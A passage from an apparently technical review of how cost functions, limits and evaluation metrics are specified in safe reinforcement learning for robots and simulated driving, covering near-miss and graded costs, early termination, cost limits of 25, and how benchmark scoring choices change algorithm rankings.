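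Time to collision (TTC) can penalize the agent for a danger that another driver created. While the car behind follows at the agent's speed, its TTC is infinite and the near-miss cost is zero, even though it is following too closely. If the agent brakes at 4 m/s² for the cyclist and the other car doesn't respond, TTC drops below 1.5 seconds within 0.2 seconds and the cost starts. This gives the agent a reason not to brake for the cyclist.

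BAP-SRL addresses such conflicts by adjusting the weight of each constraint during training, and it gives the cyclist the highest built-in priority. When Lian and colleagues kept the same measures of danger but gave all three road users the same low priority, the collision rate doubled to 18%, and collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%.

The other driving study uses a near-miss cost to correct actions after training. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) checks the proximity cost of each action a trained agent selects. In the merging task, this cost is based on the distance to the nearest vehicle. If an action's cost is above a threshold, it is replaced with a safer action. The threshold is roughly the remaining cost budget divided by the number of remaining steps, and it becomes stricter in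 dense or rapidly changing traffic. Tomashevskiy chose proximity partly because collisions are rare in short simulations, while near-collisions are common enough to measure.

Adding the filter reduced the agent's average collision rate from 0.112 to 0.012 on the merging task, and from 0.082 to 0.007 across all four driving tasks. This comparison shows the benefit of having this filter rather than none, but a filter that predicted only contact might have prevented many of the same collisions.

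The smallest distance to other vehicles mostly decreased along with the collisions. Tomashevskiy interprets this as a sign that the filter is selective rather than simply forcing the agent to keep a large gap. That is possible, and it would mean that minimum distance is a poor measure of safety here. But the figures look unreliable. For the filtered agent in the most changeable merging traffic, the collision rate is 0.0198, the proximity risk is also 0.0198 and the minimum distance is 19.80, each with a margin of ±0.007. Three different quantities are unlikely to share the same digits and margin by chance.

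### Caution and loopholes

An agent can lower its near-miss penalty by becoming too cautious. Kumar and colleagues warn that a penalty for short times to collision may lead a car to leave a very large gap, which wastes road space. They therefore add a reward that is highest when the gap is 2 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s, the speed limit in their study, this is 24.5 metres. The reward drops more steeply when the gap is too small than when it is too large.

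This second term also discourages tailgating. An agent whose only safety penalty depends on time to collision can follow another car at a distance of 1 metre without being penalised, as long as it matches that car's speed. Under the combined reward, it would lose most of the reward for keeping a suitable gap. Kumar and colleagues don't rely on the reward alone, because an agent trained with the penalty may still act dangerously. If the gap falls below a calculated safe distance, their system overrides the agent and brakes at the maximum rate.

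If near-misses and collisions count toward the same cost limit, an agent that learns to avoid near-misses can spend more steps in contact with something and still satisfy the constraint. Safety Gym has the same problem with vases and forbidden areas, which share a limit. Giving collisions a higher cost reduces how many extra steps of contact fit within the limit, but only a separate limit for collisions prevents the trade-off.

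Lian and colleagues set a separate limit for each of three road users. With a cost of 50 per collision and a limit of 0.1, the agent may hit each one in at most one episode in 500, if the costs are not discounted. In the tests, their best agent hit the cyclist in 2% of episodes, the car behind in 3% and the car alongside in 4%, which is 10 to 20 times the allowed rate.

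## Severity, duration and what happens after a collision

A separate limit for collisions still doesn't distinguish a scrape from a crash if both have the same cost. An indicator cost can even be higher for the gentler contact, because it counts steps of contact rather than collisions. A robot that slams into a wall and is clear of it by the next step incurs a cost of 1, while a robot that leans gently on the wall for 20 steps incurs a cost of 20. With a limit of 25 per episode, a robot may crash this way 25 times but may not lean on the wall for 26 steps.

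Ray and colleagues justify adding up costs by saying that equal sums typically mean equal amounts of safety risk. This is reasonable when unsafe steps are similar, such as steps inside identical hazard circles, but not for the two robots at the wall.

### Graded costs

A graded cost depends on how bad the event is. Suppose both robots have a mass of 10 kg and each step lasts 0.02 seconds. The first hits the wall at 2 m/s and stops within one step, which takes an average force of 1,000 newtons. The second presses on the wall with 5 newtons for 0.4 seconds. Four possible rules give these total costs:

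| Cost rule | Crash | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator of contact | 1 | 20 |
| Kinetic energy at impact | 20 J | 0 |
| Force multiplied by time | 20 N·s | 2 N·s |
| Force above 50 newtons, summed over steps | 950 N | 0 |

All three graded rules rank the crash as worse, but they differ in how much milder contact counts as equal to one crash. If the cost is force multiplied by time, leaning for 4 seconds is as bad as the crash. If it is kinetic energy, 100 bumps at 0.2 m/s are as bad as one crash at 2 m/s. An agent with a limit on average cost can trade one kind of contact for the other at these rates, so the designer has to decide whether the rates are acceptable.

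Driving researchers have tried several ways to grade collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues object that a flat penalty treats a minor bump at low speed the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some of the reward functions they reviewed have different penalties for different kinds of road user. Others use the damage from the collision, which a simulator can provide but which is extremely difficult to calculate on a real road. Another uses the car's speed v at the moment of collision:

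penalty = x × (v² + 0.5)

where x is a constant. The square matches the growth of kinetic energy, but the 0.5 means that the result depends on the units. If v is in metres per second, a collision at 10 m/s has 67 times the penalty of one at 1 m/s. If v is in kilometres per hour, it has 96 times the penalty. The formula also uses the car's own speed and not the speed at which the gap was closing. A car at 20 m/s that nudges one travelling at 19 m/s gets a penalty of 400.5x, while a formula based on closing speed would give 1.5x.

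Cost can also scale with depth. In CRAX's pathway task, it grows with the square of how far a walker's foot reaches into a hazard zone. A foot a tenth of the way to the centre incurs a hundredth of the cost of a foot at the centre, so 100 steps at that depth add up to the same cost as one step at the centre. If the cost were proportional to depth, ten steps would add up to that amount.

### Who sets the scale

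Limits that protect the robot itself from damage can be based on its hardware. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a light four-legged robot called Solo-12 to climb stairs and other obstacles. They limited the torque at each joint to 3 newton-metres, the most the robot's motors should produce, and the force on each foot to 50 newtons so that it would not hit the ground too hard. Both limits have a physical meaning that an engineer can check.

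Numbers for harm to people would have to come from injury research. Abouelazm and colleagues say that existing car safety standards don't define safety in a way that designers can use in a reward function, so each team chooses its own scale.

Limits are easier to choose for indicator costs, which is a good reason to prefer them. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue that people can't easily set a limit on an arbitrary cost by intuition. They mention earlier researchers who had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out what range of costs was typical. With an indicator, the average cost per step is the share of time the agent spends in the indicated behavior, so the limit is a number between 0 and 1 with an obvious meaning.

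Roy and colleagues tested this on video game characters. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, but none of 343 combinations of weights produced an agent that met all three requirements and also did well at the task. Stating the percentages directly avoids the search for weights.

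A percentage limit only describes how often something happens. Touching people 1% of the time could mean brushing past them or knocking them over. A designer can keep the limits readable and still account for severity by using more than one indicator. For example, one limit could allow contact of any kind up to 1% of the time, and another could forbid contact above 50 newtons.

### The longest run of unsafe steps

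Totals also don't show how long each violation lasts. Suppose two 1,000-step episodes each have 24 unsafe steps. In one, a robot clips the edges of eight hazards for three steps each. In the other, it stays inside one hazard for 24 steps in a row. Both episodes have a cost of 24, but if the hazard is a fire, the second robot is much more likely to burn.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure for this difference, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It describes safety during training and works as follows:

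1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes collected between updates, take the largest of these values.
3. Keep the rollouts that fall within a chosen risk level, and average their values.

In the example, the first episode has a value of 0.003 and the second 0.024. Eckel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for each third of training. Agents explore most at the beginning, and the separate calculation prevents good behaviour later from making the first third look better.

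In their experiments on one version of Circle2D, a simple navigation task, CPO had the same cost rate as WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the worst outcomes, but the two had different EMCC values. Judged by cost rate alone, the two algorithms would have seemed equally safe.

The experiments used only three training runs per algorithm, and the measure takes a maximum over each rollout, so its values aren't comparable when rollouts differ in size. Algorithms that learn only from fresh experience collected 10 to 20 episodes per rollout, while those that reuse old experience collected one. The maximum over 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value in a single episode, even for the same policy. If a policy's longest unsafe run is 100 steps in 5% of episodes and 5 steps in the rest, the average maximum is about 10 steps with one episode per rollout and 66 with 20. Taking the maximum over the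 same number of episodes for every algorithm would fix this.

The measure also ignores force, so any crash that lasts one step gets the lowest value above zero. It can therefore complement a graded cost but not replace one. Eckel and colleagues left training agents on the measure to future work, and no later paper appears to have used it. A designer could enforce something similar by adding the current number of consecutive unsafe steps to the state and assigning a cost only when that number exceeds, say, 10.

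### Steps and seconds

A limit on the number of unsafe steps depends on how long a step lasts. Tomilin and colleagues use a limit of 25 for every task in CRAX, although the length of a step varies between robots and the number of steps varies between tasks. If each unsafe step costs 1, the limit allows the following:

| Robot and task | Length of a step | Steps per episode | Unsafe time allowed | Share of episode |
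|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 0.008 s | 1,000 | 0.2 s | 2.5% |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.015 s | 2,000 | 0.375 s | 1.25% |
| Reacher (arm), reaching | 0.02 s | 200 | 0.5 s | 12.5% |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.05 s | 2,000 | 1.25 s | 1.25% |

The Ant is allowed to spend more than three times as long above its speed limit as the humanoid, and the arm is allowed to spend an eighth of each episode touching hazards. Halving the Point robot's simulation time step would double the total cost recorded for the same movements, so a policy that had satisfied the cost limit could exceed it.

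Multiplying the indicator by the length of a step would solve this for violations that last, and would put both the cost and the limit in seconds. Limiting the share of time spent in violation, as Roy and colleagues do, has a similar effect. Neither works for impacts, because a crash that takes up a single step would add less to the cost as the steps got shorter. It is better to count an impact once, when contact begins, so the agent's state must include whether it was already touching something.

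The length of a timestep also affects how much time the discount factor covers. With the same γ, a cost 100 steps away has the same weight for every robot, but 100 steps last 0.8 seconds for the Point robot and 5 seconds for the Ant. Training on discounted costs therefore takes into account a much longer period for the Ant.

### Ending the episode at first contact

Some environments end the episode at the agent's first collision. An indicator cost can then total at most 1 per episode, so every policy satisfies a limit of 25. A Lagrangian method that starts with λ at zero would leave it there, and the agent would train as if it had no constraint. The average cost per episode equals the probability of a collision, so a useful limit has to be a value such as 0.05.

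Ending the episode after a collision acts as a penalty, because the agent loses the reward it would have earned later. This penalty shrinks as the episode goes on, so an agent that knows how much time is left has little reason to be careful near the end. On the easiest level of CRAX's goal task, an unconstrained PPO agent earned about 37 points in 1,000 steps. At that rate, it would lose about 18 points if the episode ended halfway, but less than half a point if it ended ten steps early.

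Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, argue for ending episodes once the agent breaks its constraint. They prove that this doesn't change the best policy in a deterministic environment, as long as the reward for termination is low enough. Ending episodes early can also save training time, since the agent doesn't have to learn what to do in states it should never enter.

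Sun and colleagues tested ending episodes early in a maze with lava. Their agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy version and 8 of 10 on a hard one, compared with 4 and 0 for CPO and 3 and 1 for a Lagrangian method. In a car navigation task, they replaced an allowance of 50 unsafe steps with a rule that ended the episode at the first one. The agent earned more reward with fewer unsafe steps than an agent that could see its remaining allowance. Their agent also had a network that remembers recent steps, and it learned much better with this network than without it, so early endings alone don't explain these results.

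### Carrying on after a collision

If the episode continues after a collision, the consequences depend on whether the obstacle is solid. On the first level of CRAX's goal task, the robot can drive through every hazard. Tomilin and colleagues plotted one episode on this level for two agents. The PPO agent drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained with CRPO, a constrained algorithm, went around most of them and reached 31. If the hazards had been pits, the PPO agent would probably have reached very few goals.

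The second level has eight solid obstacles and eight that the robot can drive through. PPO earned 30 points on average there, compared with 73 for FOCOPS, a constrained algorithm that stayed within the limit. Robots that drive into solid obstacles may get stuck, which would give even an agent that ignores cost a reason to avoid them. But getting stuck can't fully explain PPO's lower score, since PPO with Sauté RL earned 61 points at a higher cost than plain PPO.

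A solid obstacle can also inflate the cost. A robot wedged against a pillar from step 400 could add 600 to its total by the end of the episode, although it collided only once. Collisions in these simulators also don't damage the robot. A real collision might bend a wheel or break a sensor, and the designer would have to simulate such damage for the agent to learn that crashes make the rest of the task harder.

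### Stalled learning and early exits

Ending episodes at the first violation can prevent an agent from learning at all. If nearly every episode ends after a few steps, the agent sees only the area around its starting point, a problem Sun and colleagues call "limited state visitation". The agent may also collide constantly during training, as Hao reported for the robot arm when contact ended the episode.

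The problem was worse for Solo-12, which had more than 60 constraints on its collisions, forces, joints and style of walking. Chane-Sane and colleagues compared several methods on flat ground in simulation, averaging over four training runs:

| Method | Reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends the episode | 0 | – |
| Larger violations are more likely to end it, all constraints at full strength | 0 | – |
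| N-P3O, a constrained algorithm | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

They suggest that the first method failed because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it never gets useful feedback. This could also explain why the same rule worked in the maze, where the agent starts in a safe place and has only lava to avoid.

CaT (short for "constraints as terminations") makes the ending a matter of degree. Each violation has a probability

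δ = p × min(1, violation / recent largest violation)

and the method multiplies all future reward by 1 − δ, using the largest δ among the constraints. For collisions and foot forces, p is 1. For the other constraints, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can break them at first and learn to recover. The simulation carries on after a violation, and only the reward shrinks.

The scale comes from the robot's recent behaviour. If the largest recent foot force was 100 newtons over the limit, a step that is 10 newtons over has a δ of 0.1. Once the robot has improved and its largest recent excess is 10 newtons, the same step has a δ of 1. This rescaling keeps the feedback useful throughout training, but it means δ doesn't measure harm.

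An agent may also end an episode on purpose. Roy and colleagues warn that penalties can lead an agent to end an episode as soon as possible, while bonuses can lead it to delay. In the maze, the agent loses 0.1 for each step away from the target, and an episode lasts up to 32 steps. An agent that never finds the target scores −3.2, but one that walks into lava after 8 steps scores −0.8. Until it finds the target, the agent scores higher by walking into the lava unless the penalty for ending the episode is more than 2.4. This is why the proof by Sun and colleagues requires the reward for ending an episode to be low enough. CaT avoids the problem by assuming that rewards are never negative, so the agent never benefits from losing future reward.

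Knox and colleagues found that some driving rewards also favour crashing over staying put. Even under the intersection reward described earlier, a car stuck for more than 200 seconds would score better by crashing if there were no time limit.

Early endings can also make an agent look safer than it is, because they leave little time for cost to build up. Eckel and colleagues found this in a task where a one-legged robot has a speed limit. In CRAX's speed-limit task, an episode ends when the humanoid falls, but the fall itself has no cost. FOCOPS met the cost limit on all three levels with less than a tenth of the reward that a Lagrangian method earned. The scores don't show whether its humanoid walked slowly or fell over at the start.

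Dividing the cost by the number of steps would help, since one unsafe step in a 50-step episode is a rate of 2%, but an agent could lower that rate by standing still somewhere safe. Reporting how often episodes end early, and why, would be more informative.

Sun and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to learn how to continue after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one, but trained policies aren't ideal. A robot whose training episodes all ended at first contact has no experience of what to do next, so if it runs into someone, it may keep pushing. Ending episodes at contact is therefore safest for machines that shut down on contact, while a robot that has to keep operating needs to practise backing away.

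## How the choice of limit and measure changes the results

To compare algorithms, researchers reduce thousands of episodes to a few scores. They must decide how to weigh reward against cost, how far over the limit counts as a failure, and whether to count costs during training. These decisions can change which algorithm scores best even if the robots' behavior doesn't change.

### Compliance before reward

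In 2019 Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the eighteen constrained environments of Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and three training runs per environment. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignore cost. The researchers divided each algorithm's final reward by PPO's, and did the same with the amount by which its cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
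|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it, and compare reward and cost rate only among agents that keep it. They accept an average violation "within noise of zero", so both Lagrangian methods rank above CPO, although CPO earned two to three times as much reward.

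If the same training runs are instead scored by the reward minus *w* times the cost above the limit, the winner depends on *w*. TRPO comes first when *w* is below about 0.57, CPO when it is between 0.57 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian when it is higher.

Ranking algorithms by compliance first makes sense if exceeding the limit is dangerous, but it can put a useless robot at the top. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward and still ranked above CPO, which earned 55% of PPO's reward but exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did. With the simpler Point robot, CPO matched PPO's reward and exceeded the limit by only 35% as much. Averaging over all eighteen rooms hides this difference between the robots.

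### One algorithm, two programs

Safety-Gymnasium reports cost as a multiple of the limit. On its six speed-limit tasks, PPO's cost was between 7 and 38 times the limit. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the average cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on these tasks, but this is true only of the average over all six robots. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 0.98 times the limit but was 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid.

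Ji and colleagues also compared their own implementation of FOCOPS with the original code. On level 1 of the button task with the wheeled robot, their version had a cost of 1.21 times the limit, or about 30 unsafe steps per episode, and earned 4% of PPO's reward. The original had a cost of 6.02 times the limit, or about 150 unsafe steps per episode, and earned 53% of PPO's reward. The robot's behavior appears much more cautious with their version, although both are supposed to be the same algorithm trained with the same limit.

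Whether an algorithm stays within the cost limit can also depend on its implementation. On level 1 of the goal task with the Point robot, one implementation of PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.50 times the limit, and another had a cost of 0.77 times the limit. Chance may explain part of the difference, because there were few training runs.

Ji and colleagues summarised the comparison by dividing each program's average reward by its average cost, which gave 0.52 for their version of FOCOPS and 0.39 for the original. This ratio keeps rising as cost falls, even far below the limit. An agent with 10% of PPO's reward and a cost at 10% of the limit would score 1.0, higher than the 0.9 for an agent with 90% of the reward and a cost exactly at the limit.

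### Twenty-four tasks in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026. They trained seven constrained methods and PPO on eight tasks at three levels, with ten training runs each and 500 million steps per run. They call a final policy safe if its average cost is below 25.

The table shows how many of the 24 combinations of task and level had safe results. The third column, calculated from the published costs, counts a result as safe if its cost is below 27, to allow for some chance variation. The last column shows the number of tasks on which a method earned the highest reward among methods with a cost below 25.

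| Method | Cost below 25 | Cost below 27 | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| PPO-PID (Lagrangian with controller terms) | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| P3O (penalty that grows after violations) | 17 | 21 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté RL | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | 3 | 3 | 2 |

PPO ignores cost but still counts as safe on a quarter of the level 1 tasks. Its cost was 15.0 on the pathway task and 20.2 on the height task. Both are below the limit, so every method counts as safe on these tasks without having to reduce cost. PPO also has the highest safe reward on two of the 24 tasks.

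Raising the cost limit from 25 to 27 increases the number of safe results from 14 to 21 for CRPO and from 19 to 24 for PPO-PID. At level 2, PPO-PID failed on four of the eight tasks, with costs between 25.2 and 26.5. Sauté's failures had costs between 35 and 480. A pass rate counts all these failures equally, regardless of how far they exceed the limit.

On level 1 of the goal task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. Only the PPO-Lagrangian result counts as safe, because the cost limit falls between the two. With ten runs, the uncertainty on this task is about 5%, so the 0.2 difference in cost is not meaningful.

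Whether an agent is labelled safe can also depend on when its training stops. Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate around the limit, as Liu, Zhang and Cong note in *SGPC* (2026), so evaluating the agent slightly earlier or later could reverse the label.

### Chance and ordinary settings

CRAX's scores are much more reliable with more than the customary three training runs, but even with ten, the 95% confidence interval extended around 30% either side of the average on the hardest tasks. A narrow interval can also be misleading. On the reaching and pushing tasks, the interval from the first three runs was narrower than the one from all twenty, because those three happened to produce similar scores.

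More runs do not make a comparison fair if the settings favour one method. Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings on three level 1 tasks, with three runs per setting. For most methods the cost stayed near the limit, but the reward changed a lot. The largest effects came from settings unrelated to safety.

One of these settings limits how much a single update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the pushing task rose from 25 to 81 at almost the same cost. FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, had earned 64 in the main comparison, against PPO-Lagrangian's 27, and its best result in the sweeps was 71. FOCOPS's apparent advantage on this task therefore came from a poor setting for its rivals and is weak evidence of how each method handles constraints.

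Sauté's poor results also depend on its budget discount, the γ by which it divides the remaining budget after each step. With a discount of 0.95, which adds about 5% to the budget per step, its cost was between 84 and 102 on all three tasks. With 0.999, which adds only 0.1%, it met the limit on all three, but its reward was slightly negative on two of them. The discount changes how much cost the agent may incur late in an episode, so it is part of the specification as well as the algorithm.

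The main comparison used 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for each step over budget. The guarantee for Sauté RL assumes an infinite penalty, so these results do not test it. But raising the penalty is not an easy fix, because a penalty of 20 reduced the reward below zero on all three tasks.

### Where the limit of 25 comes from

The numerical limit comes from Safety Gym, where Ray and colleagues list it among the training settings without explaining it.

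Later researchers kept the limit of 25, which makes results easier to compare. Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX both use it, and Liu and colleagues still had it as their default in November 2026, with 15 and 5 as stricter tests. Other groups have chosen very different limits. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains agents on recorded data, reports its main results at a limit of 5, which it calls stringent. An agent that meets a limit of 25 may be far from meeting that one.

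The same limit is stricter on some tasks than on others. The previous section showed that 25 unsafe steps can last anywhere from a fifth of a second to more than a second. Tasks also differ in how much an agent must change its behaviour to meet the limit. On level 1 of CRAX, PPO's cost was 15 on the pathway task and 1,153 on the humanoid's speed-limit task. An agent that behaved like PPO would already meet a limit of 25 on the pathway task but would have to cut its cost by 98% on the speed-limit task.

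Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, found that a uniform limit of 20 made rewards collapse on pushing and button tasks for every method they tested. They argue for a separate limit for each task, which is sensible, but it matters how the designer chooses the limits. A designer could easily set each limit at half of PPO's cost on that task, but this would allow the humanoid a cost of 576 per episode. Such limits would make the tasks more similar in difficulty without making the agents equally safe.

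The scale for measuring violations causes a similar problem. On CRAX's circle task, FOCOPS had a cost of 32.5 and PPO, which is unconstrained, had 45. On the speed-limit task, CRPO had a cost of 29 and PPO had 1,153. FOCOPS exceeded the limit by 30% and CRPO by 16%. Safety Gym's scale divides each agent's excess over the limit by PPO's, so their violations would be 38% and 0.4%. CRPO's violation almost disappears because PPO exceeded the limit by so much on that task.

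### Stricter and looser limits

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, and it adapted to each limit on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising the limit to 35 increased the reward.

Under an average-cost constraint, tightening the limit is likely to lose at least as much reward as loosening it by the same amount gains, whatever the algorithm. Suppose the designer has the best policy for a limit of 15 and the best for 35, and tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them. The average cost is at most 25, and the average reward is halfway between those of the two policies. The best policy for a limit of 25 must earn at least that much reward, so lowering the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much reward as raising it from 25 to 35 gains.

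The experiment included only one constrained method, so it can't show whether the ranking of methods would be different at 15 or 35.

Loosening a safety limit can't lower the best achievable reward, because every policy the stricter limit permitted is still permitted. If a trained agent earns less under the looser limit, the cause must be the training or chance, not the specification.

*OmniPiano* (2026) has an example of this kind, in which simulated robotic hands learn to play the piano. The cost is the power the hands' motors use, and the four limits range from 4.32 to 144. With CPO, the two stricter limits led to lower reward and less accurate playing, as one would expect. With CUP, another constrained algorithm, the agents trained under the loosest limit were the least accurate on average. Accuracy is not quite the same as reward, but a looser limit should not make the hands play worse.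 With three runs per limit, chance is a plausible explanation.

Both algorithms finished above the strictest limit. This doesn't prove that the limit is impossible to meet, because training lasted only 5 million steps.

Some algorithms respond much less regularly to the limit. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) varied the limit between 2.8 and 3.3 and measured how often patients' blood lactate stayed safe after 20 hours. One version of CPO was almost perfectly safe at some limits and much less safe at others. The paper recommends choosing the limit together with the algorithm.

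Adjusting the limit to suit an algorithm is reasonable if the lactate level is the real requirement and the limit is only a means of reaching it, because the designer can adjust the limit until the patients are safe. If the limit itself defines acceptable harm, adjusting it this way would give each algorithm its own standard of safety.

### Unsafe steps during training

Final scores leave out everything that happened while the agent was learning. The cost rate, described earlier, covers all of training by dividing the total cost by the number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues instead measure cumulative violation, which counts only the cost above the limit:

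cumulative violation = average over training of max(C − d, 0) / d

Here C is the average cost per episode at a given point in training and d is the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over training, was half the limit. The two measures can disagree, as in these three invented training runs with a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps:

| Cost per episode | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
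|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0.025 | 0 |
| 50 for half of training, 0 for the other half | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 40 for the first fifth, then 5 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

The last run has fewer than half as many unsafe steps as the first, but a higher cumulative violation. If every unsafe step can break a vase, the last run is the safest of the three and the cost rate is the better measure. If damage begins only above 25 unsafe steps per episode, the first run is the safest and cumulative violation is the better measure.

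Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate because it counts every unsafe step, but they note that a much longer run can average away a bad start. Suppose an agent has a cost of 100 per episode for its first million steps and 10 per episode after that. After 5 million steps its cost rate is 0.028, which is above the 0.025 that corresponds to the limit. After 10 million steps the rate is 0.019, so the agent complies, although its unsafe steps have increased from 140,000 to 190,000.

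In learning theory, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "cancel" violation, where a very safe episode makes up for an unsafe one, and "hard" violation, which adds up only the excesses. In the table's second run, the cancel violation is zero. A guarantee about hard violation is stronger because hard violation is never smaller than cancel violation.

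According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), all earlier guarantees for Lagrangian-type methods let episodes that stayed under the limit cancel out violations in other episodes. The paper proves a guarantee without this cancelling for one such algorithm. The algorithm's total hard violation, which counts only the episodes over the limit, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode approaches zero. The agent may still break the limit many times while it learns.

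CRAX shows that final scores can leave out large violations during training. On level 1 of the humanoid's speed-limit task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS all ended within the limit. All except FOCOPS, which barely learned the task, exceeded the limit during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself.

P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it had the highest cumulative violation of the four methods on seven tasks. PPO-PID had lower violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either broke the limit. P3O's faster learning may matter more than its violations for an agent that trains in a simulator, but PPO-PID would be the better choice of the two on a real robot. No method avoided violations on the pushing and circle tasks.

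### Compliance through inactivity

An agent can meet most cost limits by doing very little. On level 3 of CRAX's lift task, where a six-legged robot has to keep four of its feet off the floor, five constrained methods met the limit with costs below 2 but earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO. P3O earned the 0.1, and this is one of the eight results in which it had the highest safe reward.

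A minimum reward would exclude safe agents that earn very little. If a safe result must also have at least a quarter of PPO's reward on the same task, FOCOPS drops from 20 safe results to 10, and PPO-Lagrangian from 23 to 18. The fixed penalty keeps all 12 of its safe results and overtakes FOCOPS. This minimum changes the ranking more than many improvements to the algorithms would, but a quarter is an arbitrary choice, and on some tasks it may be impossible for a safe agent to earn that much.

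Counting completed tasks is a more direct remedy when the task has a clear end. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts the goals that an agent reaches safely, so a robot that stays parked scores zero. In environments with several rooms, reward and cost were either both high or both low for most algorithms. The paper's method did best there, but its developers had tuned it for the task, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

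Sometimes the specification pushes agents towards inactivity. Pan and colleagues studied agents that must reach a target safely while keeping a cost such as energy use low. When they set the required chance of success to zero for a one-legged robot, it stayed almost still, had the lowest cost and very rarely reached the target. Required chances between 10% and 70% led to high success rates at a moderate extra cost. Above 70%, the cost rose sharply and the success rate hardly improved.

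In the same study, Sauté RL and a method that limits costs in the worst episodes became so cautious that they often failed to reach the target. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the energy cost of moving, which arises in every state. Their choice of limit probably contributed too, because they set it at the average cost their own method had achieved, while Sauté RL tries to keep every episode within the limit. If their own policy's costs vary between episodes, it would also exceed this limit in some of them.

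Overcaution can also come from the algorithm. Many methods use a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of an action. Some designers bias its predictions upwards so that the agent does not underestimate danger. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that this can make safe and unsafe actions look alike, leaving the agent with little guidance on how to improve.

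In a simulated arm's reaching task, the agent with a critic biased toward caution had a reward of −1.5 and a cost of 3.9. With an ordinary critic, the reward was 2.0 and the cost 3.2, so the extra caution improved neither. The new method from Bethell and colleagues, which applies the bias mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high, had a reward of 3.9 and a cost of 3.2. The results varied so much that these differences are uncertain.

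On the harder button task, the proposed method earned a reward of 7.7 with a cost of 6.3, while the ordinary critic earned 2.5 with a cost of 4.0. The cost limit appears to have been 5. If so, only the ordinary critic complied, and Safety Gym's rule would rank it first although it earned about a third of the reward.

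## Who writes the cost function, and how its errors are found

The comparisons in the previous section all assume that the cost function is correct. But an agent can stay within any cost limit and still do harm that the cost function leaves out, like the robot that hits an unlisted vase in every episode. This is the basis for the first section's objection that constraints only move the problem of conveying human intentions from the reward to the cost.

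Ray and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that "don'ts" transfer better than "dos". They also suggested that separating the two makes safety requirements easier to learn, because it narrows the search, and that agents meet those requirements more reliably when they are specified as constraints. Later research bears on all three ideas.

### Learning a prohibition or a penalty

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning from an expert who obeys an unknown constraint. Both use a known reward and demonstrations in which the expert turns down actions that would earn more of it. One method learns a separate cost function, while the other learns a penalty that, when added to the reward, makes the expert's choices the best available.

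Learning the penalty took less data than learning the cost function. Yue and colleagues derived an upper limit on the number of samples each method needs, and the limit for the cost function is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The real difference may be much smaller, but the penalty was also faster to learn in their experiments. This is evidence against the idea that prohibitions are easier to learn as explicit costs.

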